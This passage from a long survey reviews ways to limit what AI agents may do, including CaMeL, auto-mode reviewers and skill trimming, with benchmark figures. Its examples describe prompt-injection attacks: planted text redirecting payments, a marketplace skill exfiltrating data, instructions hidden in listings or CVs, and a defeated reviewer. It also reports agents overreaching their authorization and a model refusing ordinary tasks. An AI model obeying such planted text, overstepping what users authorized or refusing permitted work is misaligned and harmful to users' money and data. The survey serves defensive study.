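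The 100-dollar bill is one of the cases PAuth can't settle alone. The account number is in a file, so the bank's rule contains a placeholder that no account number can match, and the bank asks the user about the payment. The agent can instead read the file first, rewrite the request with the account number highlighted, and ask the user to sign it. If an attacker has changed the number in the file, the user sees the attacker's number and has to notice that it is wrong. PAuth assumes that the request is clear and that the user reviews it carefully, and these assumptions are hard to meet in this example.

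CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), also decides early. CapScope predicts an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent has seen any project files or tool output, so text planted there can't influence the prediction. Any helper agents receive permissions within that limit. But if a user asks the agent to fix whatever a bug report describes, the prediction has to cover every fix the report might require, or some fixes will fail.

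### Permissions chosen at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) chooses permissions again each time the agent proposes tool calls. Before deployment, it examines the agent's code and runs the agent to find out which tools it actually has. It labels tools that only read data as low-risk by default, and tools that change something outside the agent as high-risk.

At each step, the calls the agent proposes determine which tools it may use. If every proposed tool is low-risk, the agent can use all the low-risk tools. If every one is high-risk, it can use only those it proposed. If the proposal includes both, the high-risk calls have to wait. A second language model then judges each high-risk call against a short summary of the task's progress.

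This filter offers less protection than it seems to. If planted text leads the agent to propose a single payment to an attacker, the filter makes that payment tool available, and only the judge can then stop the call. The judge isn't given the agent's reasoning, but it is given a summary based partly on tool results, so planted text might still reach it.

On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM had a lower attack success rate than the benchmark's own four defences, and agents completed more tasks with it than with no defence. More attacks succeeded when the researchers kept the filter but removed the judge or the summary. AgenTRIM took about 1.85 times as long as an undefended agent and cost about twice as much. It also relies on accurate risk labels, because calls to a tool wrongly labelled low-risk never reach the judge, and too many high-risk labels would send it more legitimate calls.

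### Trimming an installed skill

Some permissions come bundled with a skill, a set of written instructions and optional scripts that teaches an agent a new kind of job. Users install skills from public marketplaces. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found one called "deep-work" that records periods of focused work and charts them. It also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside account on Telegram, a messaging service, and to collect details of the user's computer and command history.

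SkillScope trims such a bundle. It generates requests that a user might make of the skill, then carries out each request twice, once normally and once with a suspicious action removed. If the user's goal is still met without the action, SkillScope flags the action as unnecessary for that request. It also flags actions that the request does not authorize. It then rewrites the skill so that a flagged action runs only when the user's request calls for it.

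In a hand-labelled test, SkillScope caught 95 of 100 skills that exceeded their tasks and wrongly flagged 6 of 100 that did not. Across 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, it found unneeded or unauthorized actions in 6,590, nearly one in ten. Trimming the skills cut the cases in which such an action ran during a task from 472 to 54. Every legitimate task in the test still worked, but 13 of the 95 skills still did something they shouldn't.

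Wu and colleagues trace some of these failures to the agent overlooking the new restrictions among the skill's other instructions. SkillScope writes many of its restrictions as text for the agent's model to follow rather than as permission checks, so they remove nothing from Reach(P). The PocketOS agent also had written instructions against destructive commands.

The removal test might also discard useful precautions. Suppose a skill backs up a file before editing it. The backup is useful only if the edit goes wrong. When the edit succeeds, the user's request is met even without the backup, so the test could class it as unnecessary.

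### Granting too much and denying too much

Let N be the set of calls a task needs, and A(P) the set of calls a policy P allows. The policy grants too much if A(P) contains calls outside N, and it denies a needed step if N contains calls outside A(P). A perfect policy makes neither error, but it can still allow harm. For example, the bill-paying assistant needs a payment call, which an attacker can misdirect.

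In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in permissions chosen by language models. Their system takes the agent's planned calls and a service's published OAuth permissions, then finds the set of permissions that covers the plan while allowing the fewest other functions. This takes some calculation because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 functions fall under more than one branch of the permission hierarchy.

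When the researchers gave language models the same plans and permissions, commercial models chose the smallest set in 70 to 83% of cases, while open models did so in 20 to 34%. The commercial models mostly erred by granting too much and rarely granted too little. For tasks across several apps, GPT-5's choices allowed an average of 1.12 times as many functions as necessary, compared with 2.19 times for Qwen3-30B, a small open model. Newer models may do better.

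MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions that the agent's plan needs, which may be more than the user's task needs. If planted text adds "delete this email" to the plan, MiniScope finds the smallest permission that allows the deletion and prompts the user to grant it. It also doesn't restrict what the agent does within a permission, so if the agent may already send email, MiniScope won't block a message whose recipient has been changed.

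Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, test whether a system that hides risky tools exposes too many or too few of them. An agent asked to summarise an email doesn't see the tool for sending email. That tool appears only when the task needs it and a trusted source, such as the user's confirmation of the recipient, has authorized its use. In their controlled tests, no risky tool appeared without authorization, and agents still completed the tasks that needed one. The defence failed when planted text could forge the authorization. It also doesn't check the arguments of a tool that has legitimately appeared.

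These systems use different measures for the two errors, so their scores are hard to compare.

| System | Measure of granting too much | Measure of denying too much |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate tasks not completed |
| PAuth | Off-task calls that pass without a question (0 of 634) | Tasks that trigger a question (29 of 100 as first worded) |
| AgenTRIM | Available tools the agent never uses (about 75%) | Legitimate tasks not completed |
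| SkillScope | Unneeded or unauthorized actions that still run (54 of the original 472) | Tasks that fail after trimming (none in the test) |
| MiniScope | Functions allowed, compared with the smallest sufficient set | Permission sets too small for the plan |
| Hidden risky tools | Risky tools visible without authorization | Tasks that fail because a needed tool never appears |

Attack success is a weak measure of excess permissions because it detects one only if an attack in the benchmark uses it. A policy that needlessly allowed the agent to delete every file would score perfectly if no attack tried to delete anything. The share of unused tools misses excess permissions that the agent does use; for example, an agent that misuses every tool it has leaves none unused. In AgenTRIM's test, the agent used 100% of the high-risk tools available to it, largely because a rule offered it only the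 high-risk tools it had just proposed.

A missing permission makes a task fail visibly, while an unnecessary one goes unnoticed until someone misuses it. This may help explain why products ask for more permissions than they need. In late 2025, Zhu and colleagues found excessive permissions in six connectors, the links that let ChatGPT and Claude use outside services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. The extra access allowed it to change and delete emails, although the product advertised only reading them.

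How strict a policy should be depends on the cost of each error. Let q be the probability that a task needs a certain permission and D the cost of blocking a needed step. Let m be the probability that someone misuses the permission if the agent holds it, and L the resulting loss. Ignoring the option of asking someone, granting the permission in advance makes sense if

q × D > m × L.

Looking up the user's Slack handle easily passes this test, but permission to email anyone usually fails it unless the request calls for email. AgenTRIM's permissive treatment of reading tools fits the same reasoning if reading carries little risk. But reading also exposes the agent to planted text and gives it private information that another permitted call could leak.

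Asking the user can reduce both errors but adds interruptions. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope would ask for confirmation on 18 to 60% of them, depending on how cautious the user was. For a simulated security-conscious user, it asked roughly a quarter as many questions as a system that requested approval for each function separately. MiniScope asks less often because its permissions are coarser, so each approval covers a whole group of functions, including some the task may not need.

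## Approval by people and by automated reviewers

Permissions narrower than MiniScope's lead to more questions. If the banking assistant may pay only approved payees, it has to ask the user about each new one, which it would never need to do if it could pay anyone. Each distinction in a policy creates another case where the agent may need something just outside its permissions, and somebody then has to decide whether to allow it. Progent and PAuth both fall back on such a decision.

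Requiring a person's approval does not prevent harm in the strict sense, because any call the person might approve is still in Reach(P). Approval can only lower p(s | P), the probability that a harmful sequence goes ahead, and by how much depends on whether the person reads the approval request.

### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs shell commands and edits files on a developer's computer. For most of its history, it asked the user for permission before doing either. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

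A high approval rate is hard to interpret because most permission prompts are for routine commands that a careful reader would approve too. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. But people reject plans for being poor as well as for being dangerous, so the difference is weak evidence that they approve prompts without reading them.

Users' settings are more informative. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can start any other program. Almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one if these are shares of all active users, or just under half did if they are shares of rule-writers. In addition, 62% of users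 had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Such a rule weakens scoping more than a careless click does, because the click allows only one call, while the rule adds almost everything the computer can do to Reach(P) and leaves it there. A narrow policy can become broad because the user gets tired of approval prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

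### A dangerous command among routine ones

As an experiment, Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed about the same throughout.

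The 13.6% rate may not hold for developers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose by approving a destructive command, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If testers who rushed through their prompts were more likely to see the command late, part of the drop reflects those testers rather than fatigue.

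These problems probably can't explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Because people refuse a smaller share of dangerous calls as a session goes on, a finer policy can make approval less effective. If all other dangerous calls go ahead, the share that a person stops is the share the policy sends to them multiplied by the share of those they refuse. Suppose that a coarse policy asks rarely and sends the person half of the dangerous calls. At the testers' early refusal rate of 17%, the person stops 0.5 × 17%, or 8.5%, of all dangerous calls. If a finer policy sends every dangerous call but pushes the session past 50 prompts, the person refuses, and so stops, only 5% of them.

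The figure of one half is invented, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires. In that model, sending the reviewer everything is less safe than sending only a selection. Blocking a call outright uses none of the reviewer's attention, but it can stop legitimate work.

### Fewer questions in plainer language

People did better in a study with shorter sessions and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

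Another group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Their prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 on average, but they blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything by hand. Perhaps a prompt seemed less suspicious when it came from their own rule, though the study didn't test that.

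For a third group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven overreaching actions, but participants still allowed them 46% of the time.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as overreach, including a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved. A participant might have wanted that call, but nobody wants a destructive shell command, so the 60% and the 13.6% measure different things.

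*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners decide what agents may do, cites earlier work on how much attention Android users pay to app permissions, and Yan cites evidence that people overlook or misunderstand permissions generally. But phone users usually make one lasting decision about whether an app may use the camera or the contacts. An agent's prompt gives the user more information, because it names a particular action, but the user may see dozens in an afternoon.

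### How the automated reviewer decides

Auto mode hands most of these questions to a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. It is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* page. Each action goes through three steps in order, and the first one that applies settles it, with some exceptions:

1. Fixed rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule prompts the user, and a narrow allow rule lets it through. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as the ones for Python.
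2. Actions that only read data, and most edits to files in the working directory, go ahead without review.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and web requests.

The reviewer also considers limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads the conversation each time, so it can lose a limit when the software shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee, and warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

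As Anthropic explains, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and text planted in a file can't reach the reviewer directly. The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case before deciding.

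That second look blocks fewer harmless actions but lets more dangerous ones through. In tests of the original version, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% across 10,000 calls by Anthropic staff. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user answers fewer questions than they would without the reviewer, but those questions come when the agent has been behaving oddly.

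If tool results are hidden, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the account number came from the bill file or from text planted elsewhere. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) proves that if an action is safe given one tool result and unsafe given another, no rule that ignores the result can be right in both cases. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to prompt injection. ToolFence's provenance rule can distinguish the bill's account number from a planted one without relying on a model.

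### Clear dangers and ambiguous requests

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and differences between the people who used each mode could account for some of the gap.

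In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so auto mode's automated reviewer had almost nothing left to stop.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that the reviewer works better than constant prompting. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation. An outside security researcher has since defeated the reviewer, as Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026).

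Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the least favorable independent figures in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which tested an earlier version in April. They wrote 128 requests for jobs such as cleaning up old files on servers. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open what to act on, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, 81.0% were not blocked.

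| What the reviewer faced | Actions in the test | Unsafe actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053, all unsafe | 11% |
| Overreach in real sessions by Anthropic staff | 52, all unsafe | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only | 160, safe and unsafe | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 253, safe and unsafe | 81.0% |

Part of the difference arises because 36.8% of the actions in the ambiguous tasks were edits to files inside the project, which did not go to the reviewer. When a command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Anthropic reasons that developers can inspect and undo such edits through version control, but this is less reassuring when the edited file controls something else. Current versions send edits to certain protected files for review, but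 most edits in the working directory still skip review.

Coverage can't be the main explanation, though, since the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it examined and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The requests were harder to judge. Sending passwords to a stranger is dangerous almost regardless of what the user said, but whether it is right to delete a group of old files depends on which files the user meant.

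Anthropic had already found this weakness. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite the shared history. Ji and colleagues built a benchmark around unclear consent, and they also attribute the gap to the different workload. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the project, so the current version may do better. How well people would do on such cases is unknown, because Anthropic's testers saw only clearly dangerous commands.

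If the request is the problem, it may be better to ask before the work starts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests that agents confirm the goal and its scope at the start instead of relying only on approval of each action. One question about which files count as old could replace dozens about individual deletions. The answer could also become a fixed rule that would still apply if consent were later misread.

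### Whether reviewers follow authorization

A capable reviewer can closely follow an explicit grant of permission. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the operation fixed and changed only the evidence of authorization. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee's delegated authority is active and forbidden once it has ended. A reviewer that judges by how risky a refund sounds will get half of these cases wrong.

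Two of the eight reviewers answered all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content and does not check authorization, let through 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

The researchers also tested 1,215 requests taken from public examples for two access-control systems. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests and refused ten of 767 permitted ones. Requiring a second reviewer to approve each request as well prevented the one wrong approval but blocked another 171 permitted requests. Users who face that many false refusals may well switch the reviewer off or broaden their permissions.

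An automated reviewer can also look strict because it fails to give usable answers. In one setup, this happened with a smaller Qwen model in about three-quarters of cases. Each failure blocked the operation, so a test that counted only blocked attacks would have given the model a high score.

Another limitation of most tests is that they record only the calls an agent happens to propose. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested defences on calls that the task didn't need. In one AgentDojo task, the agent should raise a standing rent payment to 1,200. Progent, which uses a model-generated policy, allowed that change but also allowed amounts of 0 and 0.01. Auto mode, in which a model judges each call, allowed 1,200 and refused both wrong amounts. It did better on this task than Progent's written policy, which could have restricted the amount to 1,200 but didn't.

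The test required Claude to propose each call, so the researchers told it to do so in its standing instructions. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call they presented. This is consistent with its design, since the reviewer treats what the user says as authorization. Auto mode would therefore probably approve the payment that got past ToolFence, in which the user's own request supplied a fraudster's account number.

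Neither a person nor a model can judge a command well if its text doesn't show what it does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", which normally deletes temporary build files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in their example one version of that file makes it delete the source code too. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports the effects to a reviewing model, and keeps the result or rolls it back.

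When the damage was hidden inside such tools, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, though it used an OpenAI model as its reviewer. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The researchers who built Caper also designed these tasks, around the weakness that Caper addresses. On a broader benchmark by other researchers, Caper's lead was smaller, with 6.7% of tasks ending in harm compared with at least 14.8%.

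The method works for changes that a computer can undo. Caper cuts off the network during the trial run because it can't roll back anything that leaves the machine. If the banking assistant tried to pay the bill this way, the report would show an attempted connection to the bank, and the reviewer would still have to decide whether the account number was correct.

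## Permitted actions steered by an attacker

When the banking assistant pays an attacker, it uses a permission the user gave it. The attacker doesn't need access to the account because the assistant already has it. Security engineers encountered this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

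### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used, in a file in its own directory. To let it update that file, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write any file in the directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

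Hardy traces the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources. It used the customer's authority to write debugging output and its own to write statistics, but it could not tell the operating system which of the two it meant to use. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, acts on someone's request using authority that the requester lacks.

If the compiler's own permission had covered only the statistics file, the customer could not have used it to overwrite the billing records. But a customer could still have named the statistics file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics. Hardy warns that any rival solution has to protect that file too. Cutting the compiler's permissions further can't protect it, because the compiler needs to write to that file to do its job.

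Hardy also rejects having the compiler check file names, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories and someone would have to update the check whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

His answer is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would pass in another for the output file instead of typing a name. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file and so couldn't pass one in. The statistics are also safe, because the compiler uses its own capability only in the code that writes statistics. This prevents both losses in the strict sense, and customers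 can still send output anywhere they are allowed to write.

A banking assistant could work the same way when the user picks a saved payee. The bank's software would give the agent a reference to that one account, so the agent couldn't pay a different account named in planted text. The unpaid bill is a harder case because the account number is in the file, and the user has no such reference to give the agent.

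### Why an agent is easier to confuse

The compiler's code handled the statistics and the debugging output on separate lines, so it lacked only a way to pass that distinction on. An agent's model reads the request, the bill and any planted text together, and can mix up who asked for what. Even if each account had its own capability, planted text could still lead an agent holding several to use the wrong one.

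David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less damaging. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

He recommends safeguards outside the model and cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that had read a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't forward the user's inbox. The rule would also stop the agent from paying the bill, since whoever wrote the bill has no right to spend the user's money.

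Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions it finds in outside material. In an example from Li and colleagues, a website emails the user a one-time login code and tells the agent to fetch it and enter it on a confirmation page. An agent that ignored all such instructions could not log in. The website's instruction is legitimate because it serves the user's request, but a very similar instruction in a phishing email would not be.

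### The tool filter of 2024 and what has improved since

Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tested a simple tool filter for limiting a misled agent. The model chooses its tools before reading any untrusted data and can use only those tools afterwards. The filter cut attack success to 7.5%, but it could not help in the 17% of cases where the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack.

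The researchers noted two more gaps. For some tasks, nobody can choose the tools in advance, because the result of one call determines what to do next. And in a long session, an attacker could plant text telling the agent to wait until a later request gave it the tool the attack needed. AgentDojo did not cover this case.

Later measurements of the filter found similar or lower attack success but a clear loss of utility. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 6.8% of the time with the filter, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 83% to 73%. Li and colleagues found that attacks on Qwen3-max succeeded 1.5% of the time, but utility fell from 66.3% to 48.3%.

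The models have changed more than the filter has. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when they tried. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on each of five undefended models, using a version of AgentDojo that divides its tools among several cooperating agents. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. On the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the rates were 1.5% and zero.

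Those newer results probably overstate how well the models resist attacks. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when no attack was present, and an agent can't be hijacked during a task it refuses to start. The attack texts were also fixed in advance.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found in a public competition that attackers who can adapt do better. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, an attacker who sent 1,000 such messages could expect about five to succeed.

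A model that is more resistant to attackers lowers p(s | P), the probability of a harmful sequence, but does not change Reach(P). When the task needs a dangerous tool, removing sequences from Reach(P) requires redesigning the agent.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

The best-known such design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on Willison's proposal of 2023 to divide an agent between two models, one that acts and one that reads untrusted material. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Applied to the 100-dollar bill, the steps are:

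1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the data the tools return. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: read the bill file, extract the account number, send 100 dollars to that account.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It stores the file's text in a variable whose contents the planner never sees.
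3. A second model extracts the account number from the text. This reader has no tools and can only return a value, so planted text can change the account number but can't add a call.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their labels, so the account number carries the label of the file.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, the arguments and their labels and then allows or denies the call.

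The plan limits what the agent can do before the agent reads anything an attacker might have written. If π is the plan and d is the data that tools return, then

Reach(P) = {run(π, d) : d is any possible data, and the policies allow every call}.

The attacker may control the data but not the plan. An instruction in the data to empty the account fails because the plan contains no such payment. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, and point out that data can still determine which branch of the plan runs. If the plan pays overdue bills today and schedules the others, an attacker who alters a bill's due date can decide whether it is paid today or scheduled.

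Harm remains possible because a bill with the attacker's account number is a d that makes run(π, d) harmful. The policies in step 5 are meant to prevent this. A policy can require that a payment's recipient come from a trusted source, which blocks the payment to the attacker. It also blocks the payment to the real biller, because that account number came from the file too.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

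No attack on CaMeL succeeded in Li and colleagues' AgentDojo tests. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. With policies switched on, CaMeL blocked the attack in every run that finished.

Most of this protection comes from the fixed plan. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 banking pairs of task and attack, the attack needed calls that a plan for the user's task would not include. In the other 47, the calls already in the plan could be enough for the attack. Yet even with the policies off, only five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs. However, these were AgentDojo's standard attacks, and few were designed to work within a fixed plan.

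Two of the five successful attacks came from a task in which the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The instructions weren't available when the planner wrote its plan, so it wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. This plan satisfies the definition of control-flow integrity, but it lets an attacker do almost everything they could do with an undefended agent.

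CaMeL does less well on other kinds of attack. Li and colleagues found that 12.3% of attacks hidden in tool descriptions succeeded against CaMeL with Qwen3-max. This is consistent with CaMeL's design, in which the planner reads and trusts those descriptions. CaMeL also let through 35.2% of AgentLAB's long, multi-step attacks.

Garby and colleagues also found errors in CaMeL's labels. In one case, a secret bank balance determines whether the program skips a line that would have changed a variable. The variable's value now depends on the balance, but CaMeL still labels it public, so a later step can reveal something about the balance by sending or not sending an email. An attacker can't insert this code, because the planner writes the program before it reads untrusted data. The flaw matters mainly if a planner happens to write similar code, and a better interpreter could fix it.

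The cost in completed tasks is large in every measurement.

| Measured by | Model and tasks | What changed | Fall in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injections* | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | No defence to CaMeL | 29 points |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max, AgentDojo | No defence to CaMeL | 23 points |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Five models, industrial equipment tasks | No defence to CaMeL without policies | 22 points |
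| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2, AgentDojo banking | CaMeL without policies to CaMeL with them | 29 points |

The figure from *Indirect Prompt Injections* compares that paper's undefended run with CaMeL's published score, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two experiments. The last two rows measure separate losses, one from planning in advance and the other from enforcing policies. An agent that does both could lose more than either row shows.

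Planning in advance fails when a result reveals the need for a step the plan doesn't include. An ordinary agent can add the step, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in its plan. The planner also has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so developers must document the exact format of every result. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that more capable models lose less, with an average loss of 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, compared with 21.6 across all five models.

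A better planner probably won't help as much with the tasks lost to the policies. With policies on, both models that Garby and colleagues tested completed only 37.5% of the banking tasks, because many of those tasks take a payment detail from an untrusted source. Policies also reduced task completion for TypeGuard, a system from other researchers that enforces comparable policies in a different way. It completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 workplace chat tasks with policies off and eight with them on. CaMeL completed seven with policies on.

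Li and colleagues also found that CaMeL takes about 13 times as long as an undefended agent. Some of that time is wasted when a policy denies a call near the end of a long plan. Nikolaou and colleagues reduce this waste by checking the plan before it runs. Their program checks every path through the plan for violations, such as a payment whose recipient comes from an untrusted source, and returns any it finds to the planner for repair.

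### Choosing to trust the file

Garby and colleagues recover much of the lost utility by letting the planner make exceptions. In their own agent, Randori, the plan can endorse specific outside data, marking it as trusted for a sensitive call. The planner decides this before it reads any untrusted data, so an attacker can't use planted text to request an endorsement. For the bill, the plan could endorse the account number only if it comes from the bill file, much as ToolFence's argument rules do.

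With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the share CaMeL completed with its policies on, though Randori enforces only some of those policies. Across three models, two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs. Both occurred in a task where the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

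Randori blocks that attack if the planner can't endorse anything, but this also blocks the legitimate payment. Removing endorsement cut task completion from 75% to 62.5% on one of the models. The same attack came up in CaMeL's original evaluation, which classed it as outside what CaMeL is meant to stop. Like ToolFence's record of origins, labels can't show whether the file's contents are true.

### When one agent instructs another

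Dividing a job among several agents can recreate the confused deputy problem even when each agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent delegates to a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants, but the database contained planted instructions to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

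The planted text did not change the database agent's plan or the coordinator's. But the coordinator included the summary, with the planted text, in its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treats whatever the coordinator writes as the user's request, so it added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. Each agent had kept untrusted data away from its own planner, but the text lost its "untrusted" label when it passed from one agent to the next.

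The researchers' fix is to send instructions and data separately. The coordinator writes "send the provided content to the recipient" and attaches the summary as a labelled value that the notification agent's planner can't read. On their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. The separation lowered utility by another 3.2 points on the industrial tasks, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. The fix resembles Hardy's remedy because the coordinator now passes a reference instead of text.

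### When the attacker only wants a different answer

Suppose a user asks an agent to recommend a hotel, and one hotel's listing includes an instruction for any model reading it to choose that hotel. Debenedetti and colleagues noted in 2024 that isolating the planner would not help here. In a similar example from David C, a job candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it for interview.

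Under CaMeL, the plan would fetch the listings, have the reader model pick the best one and show the user its choice. The planted text changes only that choice. CaMeL labels the answer as untrusted, but it would do the same without the planted text, because all the listings come from outside.

A permission check can't address this attack because it evaluates only tool calls, and the agent makes the same calls with the same arguments whether or not the listing contains planted text. Any policy that allows the run without planted text therefore also allows the steered one. A defence is more feasible in the bill case, because the account number differs between the two runs.

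The harm occurs when the user follows the recommendation and books a worse or more expensive hotel. Miller and Shapiro's definition of authority includes such effects, but the agent needs no permission to give bad advice.

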